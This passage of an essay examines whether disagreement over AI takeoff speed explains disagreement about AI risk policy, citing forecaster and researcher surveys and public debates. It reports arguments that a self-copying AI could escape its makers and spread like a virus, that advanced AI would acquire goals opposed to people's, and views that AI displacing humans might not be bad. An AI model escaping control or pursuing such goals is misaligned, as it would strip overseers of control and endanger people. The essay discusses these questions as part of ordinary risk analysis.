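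Rosenberg and colleagues named four main sources of disagreement, and only one was about time. The others were how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Three sceptics said their biggest disagreement with the other group was that they thought catastrophe required a long chain of events, any of which might not happen.

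A call between a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Wesley shows how hard it was to find one crux. Wesley asked whether Blake thought that AI far cleverer than people would be harmless or wouldn't arrive this century. Blake ruled out neither. Blake also thought present safeguards looked inadequate and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time, yet put the risk at roughly one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for countless possibilities nobody had thought of, and Wesley asked why nearly all of those should turn out well for humans. They still disagreed about this when the call ended, and the answer depends little on how fast AI improves.

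The sceptics also started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project thought this made their task easier, since the other side had to explain why the future would differ from the past. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade good forecasters is a strong sign that an argument is weak. Both comments are reasonable, but the assumption of slow change hasn't been reliable for AI so far. In 2022 superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025.

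### What AI researchers expect

The forecasting project was small, and its organisers chose people who disagreed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a much larger survey, conducted in October 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some of them were asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that if AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Slightly more than half thought there was at least an even chance that this was broadly correct, but fewer than a third called it likely.

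So most researchers neither dismissed the argument nor accepted it. Nearly all the experts in the smaller survey that Semafor reported thought an explosion possible, which is a weaker claim. Both sides can cite the larger survey, AI safety advocates to show that an explosion isn't a fringe idea and accelerationists to show that most researchers don't think it likely.

In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within 30 years of reaching human level, and an 80% chance that AI would dramatically speed up technological progress over the same period. Thirty years is long enough for almost anyone's idea of a gradual takeoff, so these answers show that researchers expected AI to far surpass people, but not that they expected it to happen suddenly.

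People who expect faster AI progress aren't necessarily more worried about it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% success, by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. In 2023 most of the sceptics were superforecasters, yet three years later superforecasters expected this milestone sooner than experts did. The two panels were different, and the question was about timelines, but the result is still a reason not to guess someone's forecast of AI progress from their level of worry.

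To test whether takeoff speed determines policy, researchers would have to ask the same people how long they expect takeoff to last, which policy they favour, and which they would favour if the other side were right about speed. The 2023 survey came fairly close. It asked about an intelligence explosion and also found researchers divided over whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. Comparing the same people's answers to these two questions would be informative if enough of them answered both. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI might speed up AI research and how that would affect society, but a person could agree with all of their predictions and still oppose any particular law.

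Participants in the 2023 forecasting project judged how some policies would affect the risk of catastrophe. All eleven concerned participants and six of the eleven sceptics thought a set of AI regulations would reduce it, and the other five sceptics expected no difference. The two groups disagreed more about an international pause of at least six months. Seven of the eight concerned participants who answered thought it would reduce the risk, compared with two of nine sceptics. Two other sceptics thought it would increase the risk, and five expected no change. Accelerationists could accept these answers and still oppose the policies, because they object mainly to lost growth and concentrated power.

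### When both sides agree about speed

At a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, Shapira (2026) defended three claims against a live audience: that godlike AI was coming soon, that developers wouldn't align the first such systems, and that the result would be lethal even if they did. He kept the claims separate, so the audience could dispute one without disputing the others.

The argument about timing lasted about nine minutes. One challenger didn't expect godlike AI before 2032, and Shapira said 2032 was soon enough for him. Another thought physical bottlenecks would prevent it for ten years, but was unsure about twenty because AI might improve itself. They decided they mostly agreed. Shapira said he didn't find arguing over a few years very interesting.

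The argument about alignment didn't end so easily. One challenger said that a new AI model has no desire to harm people, so there is no hidden hostility for training to cover up. Another expected advanced AI to be made of many agents whose messages people could read. A third thought that more intelligent beings value life more. Shapira answered that a single system that could copy itself might escape and spread like a computer virus, even if its makers meant well. People who agreed on the exact length of takeoff could still have all these arguments. The audience was at a conference where many people take AI risk seriously, so a less sympathetic crowd might have resisted the first claim more.

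Miessler found a similar division in the debate between Hotz and Yudkowsky. Hotz argued that we would have time to adjust and, separately, that AI had no reason to develop goals opposed to ours. Miessler thought Yudkowsky had completely answered the second argument by saying that goals are useful, so a developing AI will acquire them. Someone who disagrees with Miessler about this could expect a sudden takeoff without fearing it.

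Speed matters most to those whose policy is some form of "not yet", such as Verdon, Hotz and OpenAI. If they became convinced that a serious danger would leave no time to change course, they would have to justify their policy another way or give it up.

Distrust of central power is one such reason, and it depends much less on speed. A takeoff forecast can't show whether a company or a regulator would behave better, and it wouldn't address the objection of someone like Hotz, who refuses to live under that kind of authority.

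Someone who welcomes AI successors may not need a forecast at all, because a sudden takeoff only brings the result forward. They might still care what kind of successor it produces. Some participants in the forecasting project said that AI displacing humans as the main force in the world wouldn't necessarily be bad.

AI safety advocates, including Yudkowsky and Christiano, often deny that their case depends on speed, and the simplest version of it doesn't. But a sudden takeoff would make the case for acting early much stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe unless people intervene in time. If a gradual takeoff gives them a 90% chance of noticing and stopping the danger, waiting leaves a 0.5% risk. If a sudden takeoff gives them only a 10% chance, waiting leaves a 4.5% risk. Acting now prevents nine times as much risk in the sudden case, although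 the initial 5% is the same in both.

The calculation assumes that people would act on a warning, and those who fear AI disagree about this too. The forecasting project asked what would follow if AIs killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Of the seven concerned participants who answered, four thought this would make an existential catastrophe less likely, presumably because the world would react, and three thought it would make one more likely. For someone who thinks people have a 10% chance of responding in time even to an obvious danger, a gradual takeoff leaves the same 4.5% risk as a sudden one.
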